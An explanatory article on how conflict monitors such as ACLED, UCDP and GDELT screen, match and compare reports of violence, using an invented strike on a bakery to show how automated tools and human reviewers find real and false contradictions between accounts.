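# Human Review of Automatically Flagged Contradictions in Conflict Monitoring

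## What conflict monitors do and why their reports disagree

Conflict monitors continuously collect and assess reports about armed violence and military activity. They try to establish what happened, where and when, who was responsible and how many people died, usually from a distance. Much of their material is public, such as news articles, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Analysts call work with such material open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Organizations such as the United Nations' migration agency and the European Commission use the results to track displacement and judge whether aid has worked.

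Reports of the same attack often disagree, and monitoring teams receive more of them than they can compare by hand. Software can pick out apparent contradictions, but an analyst then has to decide what each one means.

### Who monitors conflicts

The main public sources of conflict data are event datasets, tables with one row for each battle, attack or protest. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), a non-profit organisation, produces the largest one compiled by hand. It publishes more than 375,000 events a year from over 5,000 sources in more than 100 languages. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 200 regional specialists write the records.

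The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, records only deadly violence. Its staff also code by hand, but they use software for several tasks, including retrieving, filtering and checking material (Högbladh, 2026, *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*). Eck (2018), in *Automation of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP)*, put their reading load at more than 50,000 news reports a year.

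The Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) uses software instead of human coders to read the news and assign event codes. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) trace this approach back to the Kansas Event Data System of the 1990s. GDELT updates every fifteen minutes, far faster than any human team could, but its data are quite noisy. According to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), one news event produces several rows in GDELT, one for each pair of actors and each event code, so counting rows greatly overstates the number of reports. Coverage also favours English, which leaves local reporting in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia underrepresented.

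Casualty recorders such as Airwars and Iraq Body Count document deaths from a particular war or type of weapon, incident by incident. Newsroom verification teams such as BBC Verify examine individual videos and photographs before editors rely on them. Military intelligence units combine classified material with public datasets and news feeds. All three generally use software to search and filter, and leave the judgement to people.

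### One strike in five reports

In an invented case, an explosion wrecks a bakery at 00:40 on 4 March in Talmira, a rebel-held town in a country at war. Over the next three weeks, a monitoring team receives five accounts of it.

| Account | Time of attack | Place | Attacker | Target | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's Telegram post, 4 March, 01:05 | "Just now" | Talmira | A jet, owner unknown | Bakery | At least 4 |
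| Defence ministry statement, 4 March | Night of 3 March | Veshti, 6 km from Talmira | Government artillery | Arms depot | 12 fighters "neutralized" |
| Rebel television channel, 4 March | 00:40, 4 March | Talmira | Air force of a foreign ally | Clinic | 30 "casualties" |
| Foreign news site, 5 March | 4 March | Talmira district | Air force of a foreign ally | Clinic | 30 killed |
| Human rights group, 26 March | 21:40 UTC, 3 March | Talmira | Government air force | Bakery and the flat above it | 11, with names |

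The explosion is an event, meaning one thing that happened at one place and time. Each cell of the table holds a claim, a single checkable statement taken from an account. A contradiction is a pair of claims about the same event that cannot both be true. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which tests how well language models compare two narratives, uses almost the same definition. It also separates conflicting sentences from sentences about matters the other narrative omits.

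By that definition, many of the differences in the table are not contradictions. "At least 4" is compatible with 11. Talmira is three hours ahead of UTC, so 21:40 on 3 March and 00:40 on 4 March are the same moment. Thirty casualties could be 11 dead and 19 wounded. Three disputes remain: whether 30 people were killed or 11, whether the strike hit a clinic or a bakery, and whether a foreign air force or the government's own carried it out. The ministry's statement is harder to classify because it may be a false account of the bakery strike or a true account of another attack in Veshti. If it describes another attack, it doesn't contradict the other reports.

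### Where the differences come from

The resident counted bodies in the dark, 25 minutes after the explosion, and some of the wounded died later. Hart (2025), in *Assessing Challenges*, a conference talk by ACLED's head of global data collection, noted that death tolls often change after the first reports. Whole events also enter the data late. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's African data every week for almost a year. Their copy of 30 June 2024 held 445 events for the week of 17 June, and the December copy held 870 for that week. More than half of all events appeared within two weeks, and deadlier events appeared sooner. A reviewer who looks into a contradiction in its first days may therefore not yet have the account that would resolve it.

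Other gaps, particularly between totals, come from differences in definition. UCDP counts an event only if an organised actor used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result. ACLED also records riots, protests and attacks that killed nobody. *Mapping the long-term trajectories of political violence in Africa* (2026) gives this difference as a reason for its choice of data. If everyone in the bakery had survived, ACLED would have an entry for Talmira and UCDP would not, and both would be applying their own definitions correctly.

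Translation turned the rebel channel's 30 casualties into the foreign site's 30 killed. The ministry's "neutralized" is ambiguous even in the original language. It can mean killed, captured or driven off, so UCDP's coders count it as zero deaths unless the context shows that it means killed. Locations can also be misreported. Razakason and colleagues describe how the political scientist Nils Weidmann compared press-based UCDP data with military incident reports from Afghanistan. The press reports had the district-level pattern roughly right but were much less accurate at finer scales, while their casualty counts were comparatively accurate. The six-kilometre discrepancy between Talmira and Veshti could therefore be an honest error.

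Reports also disagree because the people making them have interests. Armed groups inflate their own successes and play down those of their opponents, as ACLED acknowledges in its *FAQs* (2023), yet in remote areas they may be the only regular source. ACLED therefore assesses each source separately for each place. It accepts Telegram reports about Islamic State in Iraq but rejects them for Burkina Faso, where the group has little presence. Even observers with nothing to hide record different parts of the violence. When Christian Davenport and Patrick Ball compared records of killings in Guatemala between 1977 and 1995, they found that newspapers focused on towns, human rights organisations focused on incidents with many dead, and eyewitness interviews highlighted killings in the countryside.

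The foreign news site sent nobody to Talmira and copied the rebel channel's account, so two of the five accounts have a single origin. A reader who counts headlines will think the clinic story has independent support. This is circular reporting, and it does not corroborate the claim, because corroboration must come from a source that did not get the claim from the first one. ACLED similarly says of its own work that adding sources does not by itself make data more reliable and can amplify existing biases. Monitors also use one another's data. Högbladh lists Airwars and Iraq Body Count among UCDP's sources for Iraq, so a match between UCDP and either of them may be one observation that both organisations published.

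Some accounts are lies. Governments and armed groups have reasons to conceal an attack, misreport where it happened or blame someone else for it, and they sometimes use fabricated footage to do so. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) summarises a European Commission workshop in March 2025, where panellists said that manipulation by actors on the ground is one reason reliable conflict data are hard to get. An analyst cannot tell from the wording of the ministry's statement whether the ministry was lying, mistaken or describing Veshti.

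### Flags, thresholds and their errors

Software that looks for contradictions typically scores each pair of claims. If the score passes a set threshold, the software flags the pair as a possible contradiction. An analyst, called the reviewer, then decides whether the contradiction is real and what the record should contain.

Suppose the software compares 1,000 pairs of claims, and 50 of the pairs contain a real contradiction. The base rate, the share of pairs that contain a real contradiction, is 5%. The software flags 80 pairs, and reviewers find that 40 of the flags are correct. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the software flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. A higher threshold for flagging would normally produce fewer false alarms but miss more real contradictions.

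Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs were contradictory, the same software would find 8 of them and raise about 42 false alarms, so precision would drop to 16%. Reviewers also make errors, including those caused by automation bias, the habit of following a system's output when it is wrong.

### From incoming report to published record

Analysts first choose which sources to watch. They or their software then triage the incoming material by urgency or relevance, which determines what people see first and what they never see. The team matches each report to an event, breaks it into claims, and compares those with other claims about the same event. A reviewer checks any contradiction against further evidence. The team then records and publishes a result, and corrects it if better evidence turns up.

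ACLED repeats this cycle every week. Researchers who know the local languages read a fixed list of sources and record who did what, where and when. According to ACLED (2023), the researchers check their own entries, a research manager compares entries across the region, and a final reviewer checks for consistency between regions. Automated cleaning and format checks come only after these three human rounds. UCDP runs more than 50 automatic tests for problems such as misplaced coordinates and misused death estimates, and human coders make every change to the data. Automated checks like these catch records that are badly formed or inconsistent with the rest of the database, but a coder still has to weigh the ministry's account against the rebel channel's.

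The human coders seem to be careful. Semnani and colleagues report that ACLED internally checked 1,265 randomly chosen events and found 5 wrong event types, 32 missing participants, 12 inaccurate locations and 30 other problems. Fewer than 1% of the individual labels were wrong. But the checkers compared the records with ACLED's codebook, so the figure measures how well coders follow the rules, not how often the sources misled them. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) write in *The underreported death toll of wars* that the extent of bias in the underlying reports is unknown, and they surveyed UCDP's own coders to quantify it.

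Attempts to automate the coding have had mixed results. Eck tested software at UCDP with a Swedish research institute. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number, ranged from 30% to almost 100% across 17 labelling tasks, and the project concluded that the tools would save coders very little time. On ACLED's material, Semnani and colleagues got an F1 score of 58% from their best system without task-specific training, and about 20 points more from models they had trained for the task. Muki and Owolabi tested four small general-purpose models on events in Nigeria and Cameroon. The models classified 62% to 79% of event types correctly, and one, Gemma, misclassified up to 18% of battles as attacks on civilians. Two models trained on ACLED's African records reached 94% to 97%, though they still treated state and non-state actors differently. Muki and Owolabi judged current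 models unready for unsupervised use. All of these experiments used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what software can now do. The experiments also tested event labelling, which is easier than deciding which of two accounts to believe.

### Automated screening since 2022

Early warning is the branch of conflict monitoring that tries to alert governments and communities before violence breaks out or spreads. Panic (2022), in *Can Emerging Technologies Lead a Revival of Conflict Early Warning/Early Action?*, reported that dealing with false information in this field was labour-intensive and relied on human interpreters. She found no models that automatically screened out even some of the bad information to reduce the reviewers' work. The study, which New York University's Center on International Cooperation published in April 2022, drew on a May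 2021 online workshop with more than 1,000 participants from 90 countries. This was not a systematic search, so it could have missed a system that nobody presented.

Panic's examples show what people did instead. In Ethiopia's early-warning system, nobody acted on a media report until local officials had marked it true or false. In eastern Congo, the Kivu Security Tracker received large numbers of WhatsApp reports and recruited researchers, journalists and activists near the violence to verify them in person. Some work was already automated in Syria, where the company Hala Systems ran software that flagged social media posts about airstrikes and matched them with observed aircraft movements. The software selected posts by relevance and went some way towards corroborating them, in order to improve warnings of the next strike. The gap Panic identified was in testing whether reports were true.

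Since then, most new automation has left that gap unfilled. By November 2025, according to Hart, ACLED had added targeted scraping of sources, automated tagging and selective use of AI to its human coding. It now automatically tags attacks on energy, health, education and housing in Ukraine. Build Up's *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) documents a project in which peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan helped to train classifiers for hate speech and polarisation. These tools find and sort material, but none of them tests whether a report is true. Hive Mind's *Monitoring digital threats to information integrity with AI supported tools* likewise advises practitioners that AI can organise data and make verification easier, but does not verify the data itself. Uptake is also uneven. In a survey for the Commission's 2025 workshop, most of the policymakers who responded used quantitative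 data regularly, but few had adopted AI tools.

General-purpose language models often fail to mention that sources conflict, even when they are given all of them. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted two conflicting answers in a body of text and asked models a question about it. When the text was about 1,000 words long, the models nearly always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but in some tests the researchers removed that instruction, and the models still missed a large majority of the conflicts. An analyst who gave such a model the five Talmira accounts and asked for the death toll might well get 30, or 11, with no sign that the accounts disagree.

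## Selecting reports and matching them to events

In that experiment the researchers put both conflicting answers into the text, whereas a monitoring team has to find its conflicting accounts first. The five Talmira accounts would arrive in several languages, among thousands of articles on other subjects, with nothing to mark them as belonging together. Software does much of the screening and matching before anyone compares claims, and an error at either step can remove a contradiction before anyone has looked for it.

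### Screening for relevance

*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) describes an attempt to match newswire articles to the events in UCDP's data. The attempt matched 54,669 articles, while about 2.1 million others contained the search terms but matched no event. Some of those used the language of war for sport, company news or disease. Others concerned a real conflict but reported no deadly fighting, as a story about peace talks or a minister's denial might. The study argues that a filter should link this second group to the right conflict instead of discarding it with the first.

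In 2015, the political scientists Mihai Croicu and Nils Weidmann described an early filter for the Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database, which records protests. They had about 250,000 articles that human coders had already read. Only about 2% were relevant, so a program could be 98% accurate by rejecting everything. Croicu and Weidmann therefore drew 50 balanced samples, each with 1,200 relevant and 1,200 irrelevant articles, and trained two standard kinds of text classifier on each sample, for a total of 100 classifiers. Each classifier labeled an article relevant or irrelevant based only on which common words and word pairs it contained. An article went on to the human coders if the share of classifiers that labeled it relevant reached a cutoff.

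Croicu and Weidmann tested the filter on 18 countries, each time leaving the test country out of the training data. At a cutoff of 0.05, where five votes out of 100 were enough to keep an article, it kept 93% of the relevant articles on average and removed 56% of the irrelevant ones. They estimated the saving at up to 200 working days. At a cutoff of 0.75, it removed 80% of the irrelevant articles but kept only 80% of the relevant ones. In a batch of 10,000 articles, 200 of them relevant, the low cutoff would leave coders 4,498 to read and lose 14 relevant ones. The high cutoff would leave 2,120 and lose 40. They chose the low cutoff because coders can discard irrelevant articles but will never see relevant ones that the filter rejected. The high cutoff also worked unevenly across countries, keeping 90% of the relevant articles from Kyrgyzstan but little more than half of those from Venezuela.

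Losing one article does little harm when twenty outlets have covered a protest in a capital city, but in a district with one local reporter, the lost article may be the only record of the event. If a filter misses one relevant article in five at random, it would miss an event with three articles less than once in a hundred times, but an event with a single article one time in five. Croicu and Weidmann made the same point about regions with little reporting, where another article is unlikely to make up for the lost one. Their filter found every relevant article in Turkmenistan and Belarus.

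### How a filter loses one side of a dispute

A filter is more likely to lose a contradiction than an event, because both reports must pass the filter for the contradiction to be found. If two reports of a strike disagree and the filter again loses one article in five, at least one report passes 96% of the time, but both pass only 64% of the time. In the remaining cases, the strike usually still enters the database, but with only one version of what happened and nothing to flag. A filter that keeps 93% of relevant articles would keep both reports about 86% of the time. These figures assume that losses are random, but denials may be lost more often than other reports because they often describe no violence.

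Some systems remove denials on purpose. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that produces POLECAT, a global machine-coded event dataset. To avoid recording events that, according to the source, had not happened, the software used a grammar tool to find negated verbs and deleted the sentences that contained them. This is reasonable for counting events but a serious fault for finding contradictions, because it would delete "our aircraft did not strike Talmira" and keep the accusation. Halterman and colleagues hoped to replace the deletion with a tag for negated events. The software also dropped "composite" articles, which cover several stories, and read only about the first 1,024 characters of the rest, so it could miss the accused party's reply, which reporters often put near the end.

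A database's definition of relevance can have the same effect. The Global Terrorism Database, based at the University of Maryland, excludes violence by states, according to Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*. If the ministry had blamed the bakery explosion on a rebel car bomb, its statement could qualify for the database, while every account of a government or foreign air strike would be excluded. Coders who applied the rule report by report would keep only the ministry's version.

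### What language models have changed

Croicu and Weidmann needed a quarter of a million hand-coded articles to train and test their filter. A team can now give a language model the question in plain words. Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025) did this for *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, with 235,000 scanned Spanish-language newspaper articles about violence in Colombia between 1992 and 2022. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify whether each article was primarily about one specific battle, attack or incident, and kept the 107,445 articles that it classified as such. The same model extracted the details, and the team checked 514 articles by hand. The location was right in 507 of them, but there were 53 errors in the number of victims. In one case the model gave 14 victims for an attack that killed 14 people and injured 23. Four of the 514 scans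 produced unreadable text, but the model still produced answers for them.

Articles that each covered several attacks caused the most trouble, because the model attached victims and perpetrators to the wrong incident. Anderson and colleagues discarded 59,380 of them, assuming that newspapers would also have reported each attack separately. That assumption is plausible for a massacre in a large city but less safe for a killing in a remote village, which may appear only as one line in a weekly round-up.

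Screening by type of violence can introduce its own bias. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested language-model coding of political violence in Pakistan. The model found 96% of attacks on the state but only 54% of government attacks on civilians and 50% of terrorism. Each figure is based on 50 examples, so they are rough, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Two rounds of changes to the coding instructions did not help, and recall for terrorism fell to 42%. The model gave the missed articles some other label, so they would still be in the archive. But a team that read only the articles labelled as attacks on civilians would miss nearly half of the government's attacks on civilians.

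Better models should reduce errors of this kind, but they will not prevent losses caused by design decisions, such as deleting denials or dropping round-ups.

### Propaganda in a Myanmar crisis tool

A relevance filter checks whether a report is about the right subject, so propaganda usually passes it. CDAC Network's *Snapshot* (2025) describes how the magnitude 7.7 earthquake of March 2025 hit people in Myanmar who were already living with armed conflict, displacement and digital repression. Reliable information was scarce. In UNDP's *Hours after the Myanmar quake*, staff of the Myanmar Information Management Unit (MIMU) explain that damage to roads and communications made it hard to reach affected areas. They drew their first maps of likely damage from social media and scraped news sites.

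The organisation Data Friendly Space was running an AI tool, GANNET SituationHub, to produce overviews of the situation. The tool retrieves passages from a stored collection of documents, and a language model writes a summary from them. People choose the sources, but the tool takes in their content automatically. According to the organisation's own account, Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm*, the tool ingested media that reviewers later identified as government propaganda. This material had the wording and layout of ordinary crisis updates, and the tool could not tell them apart, so the propaganda reached the analytical output. MIMU noticed it during a manual review. Data Friendly Space's staff then overrode the tool's intake and excluded the material from the analysis that would guide relief decisions.

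Mahanta and Johnson do not say what the propaganda claimed or how long it stayed in the system. The case shows that an outside reviewer with local knowledge caught something the software had missed, but it does not show how often such material gets through. They also report a simpler failure, in which a wrongly tagged file led the tool to cite a UNICEF appeal document for information that came from a similar report on Cameroon.

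Excluding the propaganda was right for a relief overview. But a conflict monitor has a reason to keep such material, clearly labelled and out of its totals, because a false official account is one side of a contradiction. If the Talmira team deleted the ministry's statement as propaganda, it would have no record that the government had denied hitting the bakery, and it could not tell if the ministry later changed its story.

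### Deciding which reports describe the same event

After collecting reports, a team needs a rule for where one event ends and the next begins. ACLED defines an event by its actors, a specific named location and a specific day. To avoid double counting, it also records violence that happens together as one event. If ground troops had been fighting in Talmira when the bomb fell, ACLED would record a single battle and include the bakery deaths in its total. A casualty recorder that counts only deaths from the strike would report fewer, and software comparing the two records could flag a false contradiction.

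Before comparing dates, the software has to separate the day of the attack from the day of publication and convert the reports to one time zone. Otherwise, two of the Talmira accounts will seem to describe different nights. Vague dates also need context. Gu and colleagues give the example of two reports from the Philippines, one about an attack "on Sunday" in Barangay Palampas and the other about an incident there on 20 February. A reader has to know that 20 February 2022 was a Sunday to see that the dates match.

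Places are harder to match, since one report may name a street and another only the province. A matcher has to allow some distance between two locations, and the right distance depends on how precise each report is. ACLED gives every location and date a precision code from 1 to 3, which software could use to widen or narrow the search. Working at too coarse a level also causes errors. Mahanta and Johnson found that their tool combined Gaza and the West Bank into one picture, although conditions in the two were very different. The team had to reconfigure it to work by governorate.

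Armed groups go by several names, so ACLED (2023) records each one under a single standard name to avoid coding it twice. This matching is difficult to automate. Semnani and colleagues built a database of 10,707 actors from ACLED's records, with a short description of each, and tested how well systems could identify which ones an article was about. Many were local militias or party branches with no Wikipedia page. The best system without task-specific training reached an F1 score of 45.7%, compared with 23.7% for the previous method, but was 37 points behind models trained on the task. Even trained models often have to identify new actors, as 44% of those in the later test articles had not appeared in the training articles.

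Matching reports by event type can also fail, because loaded language can change the type that software assigns. Muki and Owolabi inserted phrases that cast an armed actor as illegitimate into descriptions of clear-cut events. Among the small general-purpose models they tested, this changed the label in up to 67% of cases in Cameroon and 34% in Nigeria. Software could therefore label opposing sides' reports of the same raid differently, one as a battle and the other as an attack on civilians, and a matcher that required the same event type would not pair them.

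### Two matchers at work

Anderson and colleagues labelled duplicates by hand in 2,245 articles and trained a classifier on pairs of them. Its inputs were the number of days between the dates, whether the places overlapped, whether the same armed groups and types of violence appeared, and how similar the wording was. Similarity of the original Spanish text mattered most, followed by place. In a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the classifier correctly matched 95% of the pairs that described the same event, but wrongly matched 28% of those that did not.

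That second figure would be disastrous in a real archive, where almost every pair of articles describes two different events. The team therefore compared only events dated within a month of each other and raised the score needed for a match to 0.95. At that threshold, the overall share of duplicates came close to the share in the hand-labelled sample, but this does not prove that the software joined the right articles. The team also required every article in a group to match every other one. If report A matched B and B matched C, but A did not match C, the three could not form one event. This rule prevents a chain of loose matches from merging separate attacks, though it may also leave out a genuine report that differs too much from one of the others.

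Gu and colleagues tested several methods on 500 documents from February 2022, which experts at the Global Terrorism Database had sorted into 371 events. The database's existing system scored documents by the words they shared. Another method used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and can be similar even when reports are worded differently. The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini pairs of documents and asked whether each pair described the same incident.

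| Method | Precision | Recall | Groups identical to the experts' (of 371) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (existing system) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 12 |
| Embeddings | 0.89 | 0.51 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole documents | 0.36 | 0.35 | 105 |
| GPT-4o mini, documents first split by incident | 0.65 | 0.66 | 203 |

Splitting the documents made the largest difference to the language model, because many of them were digests of several attacks. Splitting round-ups is better than discarding them, which is what the Colombian project did. Even so, the best method reproduced only 55% of the experts' groups. It is also expensive at scale, because comparing every pair among 500 documents takes 124,750 comparisons, and among 5,000 it takes about 12.5 million. Gu and colleagues suggest using the cheap word scores to rule out most pairs first, which would save money but lose any true match whose two reports share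 few words.

Their results lend some support to ACLED's argument for human researchers, which is that machines have difficulty telling events apart and so automated collection produces many duplicates. ACLED has an interest in that conclusion, since its product depends on human coding. Simple fixes do help with the more obvious duplicates. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* handles GDELT's repeated rows by counting each web address once, although a news agency story copied by fifty sites would still count fifty times.

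### False contradictions and hidden ones

Suppose the ministry's statement is true, and the government did shell an arms depot in Veshti on the night of the bakery strike. A matcher that tolerates a gap of six kilometres may merge the two attacks. The software would then flag three contradictions: 12 dead fighters against 11 named residents, artillery against aircraft, and a depot against a bakery. All three would be false, and a reviewer could spend a day on them before realising there had been two attacks.

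Now suppose the statement is a false account of the bakery strike. Because it gives a different town, weapon and target, a stricter matcher would create a second event. The database would then show two attacks and 23 deaths when there had been one attack and 11 deaths. The software would flag nothing, because it compares claims only within an event. A wrong merge at least produces a flag that somebody will look at.

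Matchers are also most likely to separate reports of the same event when the accounts disagree most. They group reports by similarities in place, actors, type of attack and wording, which are often the details in dispute. The foreign news site's copy of the rebel channel's story would match the original easily, but the ministry's version would match nothing. A matcher tuned to find duplicates will thus tend to group only the reports that agree. A team looking for contradictions needs a looser rule, and it should keep doubtful pairs as "possibly the same event" for a reviewer to judge instead of forcing a yes or no.

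The measured overlap between two datasets depends on the matching rule. Anderson and colleagues compared their data with the Center for Historical Memory's archive, which is backed by the Colombian government. When events had to be within 20 kilometres of each other and all the armed parties had to match, 5.9% of their events also appeared in the archive. When the limit was 40 kilometres and only some of the parties had to match, 10.2% did. Neither figure is the true overlap, and publishing either one without its rule would mislead readers.

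Matching reports correctly doesn't help a reviewer compare them if the software then discards all but one. The Colombian project kept only the most informative article for each event and removed 27% of its articles as duplicates. That makes sense for counting attacks, but it also removes any rival death tolls in the discarded articles. In one of the project's own examples, the archive lists a death in San Pablo in June 2011 as a bombing by the Colombian Air Force. A newspaper article about the same death also reports an alleged bombing, but adds that preliminary forensic reports found four gunshot wounds in the body of the victim, a 17-year-old boy. The two causes may be compatible, for instance if troops or aircraft also opened fire, but a reviewer needs to see both records to raise the question.

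### Reports that arrive late

Matching is never quite finished, because reports keep coming. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED data weekly and found that the African total for one week almost doubled in six months. About 84% of events had appeared within 20 weeks of the attack, and about 90% within 100 weeks. Many of the late additions arrived in bulk. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan from a single source, all of them more than 40 weeks old. A delivery of that size can create thousands of duplicates if nobody matches it against the existing records.

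Delays varied by type of event and by country. Protests tended to appear soonest, while battles and attacks on civilians took longest once the researchers had allowed for differences between countries. Events appeared faster in democracies than in closed autocracies, and slowest in electoral autocracies. Internet access and lighter government censorship also went with faster reporting. In Sudan, many events appeared in the first five weeks, and the chance of a missing event turning up then fell until about week 15 before rising again. In Cameroon, that chance peaked around week 13. A matcher that stopped looking for new reports after a month would therefore do much worse in Cameroon than in Sudan.

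These figures measure when an event first appears in ACLED, not how late a second or third account of it arrives, which matters more for contradictions. In Talmira, the most detailed account came 22 days after the strike. Software that compared new reports only with the previous two weeks' intake would have filed it as a new attack. Searching by the date of the attack instead of the date of arrival avoids this. ACLED also keeps an event's identifier unchanged when its details change, so a late account can be added to the existing entry.

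Late reports can also create false contradictions within a correctly matched event. Gu and colleagues found an early report of five people injured in an attack and a later one of at least eight wounded. They note that both language models and poorly trained annotators struggle with such sequences. Software that stores only the numbers would flag five and eight as a contradiction. If it also stores when each source made its count, a reviewer can see that the second figure may have replaced the first.

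## Detecting contradictions automatically

Once a team has grouped its reports by event, software can search them for pairs of claims that cannot both be true. It has to find statements about the same point, then classify them as conflicting or as differing only in wording, precision or date. Most published tests use encyclopedia articles, social media posts or general news, and only a few use reports from wars.

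### Kinds of contradiction

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) sorts 331 contradictions from English Wikipedia into seven types. The right-hand column illustrates these types with the invented strike on Talmira.

| Type | Share of contradictions | What it could look like in Talmira |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 54.7% | 30 dead, or 11 |
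| Logical | 17.5% | Government aircraft hit the town, or did not |
| Definition | 10.6% | Two totals that use "civilian" differently |
| Temporal | 7.9% | The strike came before a ceasefire, or after it |
| Named entity | 6.0% | The government's air force, or a foreign ally's |
| Categorical | 2.1% | A bakery, or a clinic |
| Spatial | 1.2% | Talmira, or Veshti |

The shares would probably look different in war reporting. Of the numerical contradictions, 42% were off by one, often because two history articles gave adjacent years for the same thing. Disputes over who carried out an attack, which are rare in an encyclopedia, are routine in a war. The list in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* is closer to what a monitor needs. It includes different numbers, causes, actors or times, and cases where one side confirms what the other denies. But it also counts opposing judgements of the same thing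 as a conflict. Software that followed it would flag two reports as contradictory if one called a strike a crime and the other called it a success, even if they agreed on every fact.

Contradictions also differ in how many documents are needed to detect them. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), which tests language models on finding contradictions in documents returned by a search, distinguishes conflicts within one document, conflicts between two, and conflicts that appear only when a third is added. Suppose that one report identifies the type of jet over Talmira and another blames the foreign ally's air force. The two claims are compatible unless a third document, such as an inventory, shows that the ally owns no jets of that type. Software that compares reports two at a time would miss the contradiction.

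The GDELT Project's *Discerning Certainty Amidst Chaos* describes a CNN page that contradicted itself early in the coronavirus outbreak in China. A breaking report gave the death toll as "4,610 confirmed cases", while a box on the same page listed 106 deaths and 4,600 cases. A person would guess that the reporter had confused cases with deaths, but a program that extracts counts could not determine whether the report was wrong or the box was out of date. CNN corrected the report after about 15 minutes, the interval between GDELT updates, so a similar system could easily have recorded 4,610 deaths.

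### Differences that only look like contradictions

Rounding is the simplest case. If one source gives a town's population as 4.8 million and another as 5 million, the figures conflict only if the second source meant exactly 5 million. Semnani and colleagues had to write rules for such cases before their annotators could label them consistently. A monitor needs similar rules for comparing "about 30 dead" with a count of 28, and for vague words such as "dozens".

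A date tolerance that suits one subject can be useless in another. The system in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (2025) uses a language model to compare sources on an event's place, time and content, and finds that they disagree most often on time. It treats dates less than a month apart as a consensus and dates one to three months apart as partial agreement. In a town under regular bombardment, that rule would treat reports of two strikes two weeks apart as consistent reports of a single strike.

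The software also needs a rule for updated tolls. *Narrative Consolidation* (2025), which deals with merging several accounts of one event, suggests letting software choose the newest version, and showing versions side by side when there is no basis for choosing between them. Choosing the newest would be risky in Talmira, though, because the foreign news site's copy of the rebel channel's story has a later date but no new information.

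To detect contradictions between death tolls, a program needs to account for how the categories of people counted overlap. "Twelve soldiers died" and "15 people died" can both be true if three of the dead were not soldiers. But if the reports are "15 soldiers died" and "12 people died", they cannot both be complete counts, because the total for people should include the soldiers. A program that compares only the numbers will treat the two pairs alike.

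The hardest cases involve attribution. "The ministry says it hit an arms depot" can be true even if there was no depot, because it is a claim about what the ministry said. If the software accepts it as compatible with "the strike hit a bakery", it will miss most disputes between warring sides, since reporters usually attribute such claims. If it drops "the ministry says", it presents the ministry's claim as fact. The software therefore has to compare the content of the two claims and record who made each one.

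### Extracting the claims

Detection systems usually begin by splitting text into single claims, which researchers call atomic facts. "A jet hit a bakery in Talmira at 00:40, killing at least four" contains separate claims about the weapon, the target, the time and the toll. Each claim must include the place and date, or the software may later compare it with a claim about another strike.

Extracting facts from text introduces errors more often than it might seem. Semnani and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn 10,000 Wikipedia passages into 89,300 facts. An initial filter reduced these to 1,880 that might contradict other text. Annotators compared each of the 1,880 with its source paragraph and accepted only 955. The failure rate among all 89,300 was probably lower, because a garbled fact is more likely than a correct one to clash with other text and so pass the filter.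 For the same reason, extraction errors tend to appear among the contradictions flagged for a monitoring team. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, separates conflicts that exist in the sources from those that annotators or models introduce.

Some projects have recorded the type of claim as well as its content. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026) sorted claims about the war in Ukraine into six types: direct statements of fact, claims attributed to somebody, denials, accounts taken from other media, official statements of intent, and expert assessments. With those labels, software can record a denial as a denial. But they removed datelines such as "KYIV, March 3 –" as clutter when preparing the text. They kept the publication date in a separate field, but a dateline also shows where the reporter was, which a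 reviewer would want to know when two reports disagree.

### Judging pairs of claims

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text supports another, refutes it, or does neither. For example, "The strike killed 11 people" supports "The strike killed several people", refutes "Nobody died in the strike", and neither supports nor refutes "A government jet carried out the strike". The third answer matters because most pairs of claims are unrelated. Software that measured only support would give low scores both to contradictions and to reports that did not mention the subject.

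Comparing every claim with every other one takes as much computation as comparing every pair of documents. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarising system that avoids most of these comparisons. The system first groups claims with similar embeddings, so that several statements of the same fact become one claim with several sources. It then compares claims from different groups only if they have similar embeddings or share a name or a number. If the NLI model finds a contradiction in either direction with enough confidence, the system links the two claims as a conflict.

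Grouping claims by the similarity of their embeddings can make a contradiction look like corroboration. "30 killed" and "47 killed" have very similar embeddings, so the software could merge them into one claim and list both sources as support for it. The system therefore merges two claims only if each implies the other. With this check, 90% of the merged pairs belonged together, compared with 71% without it. These figures do not measure how many contradictions the system found.

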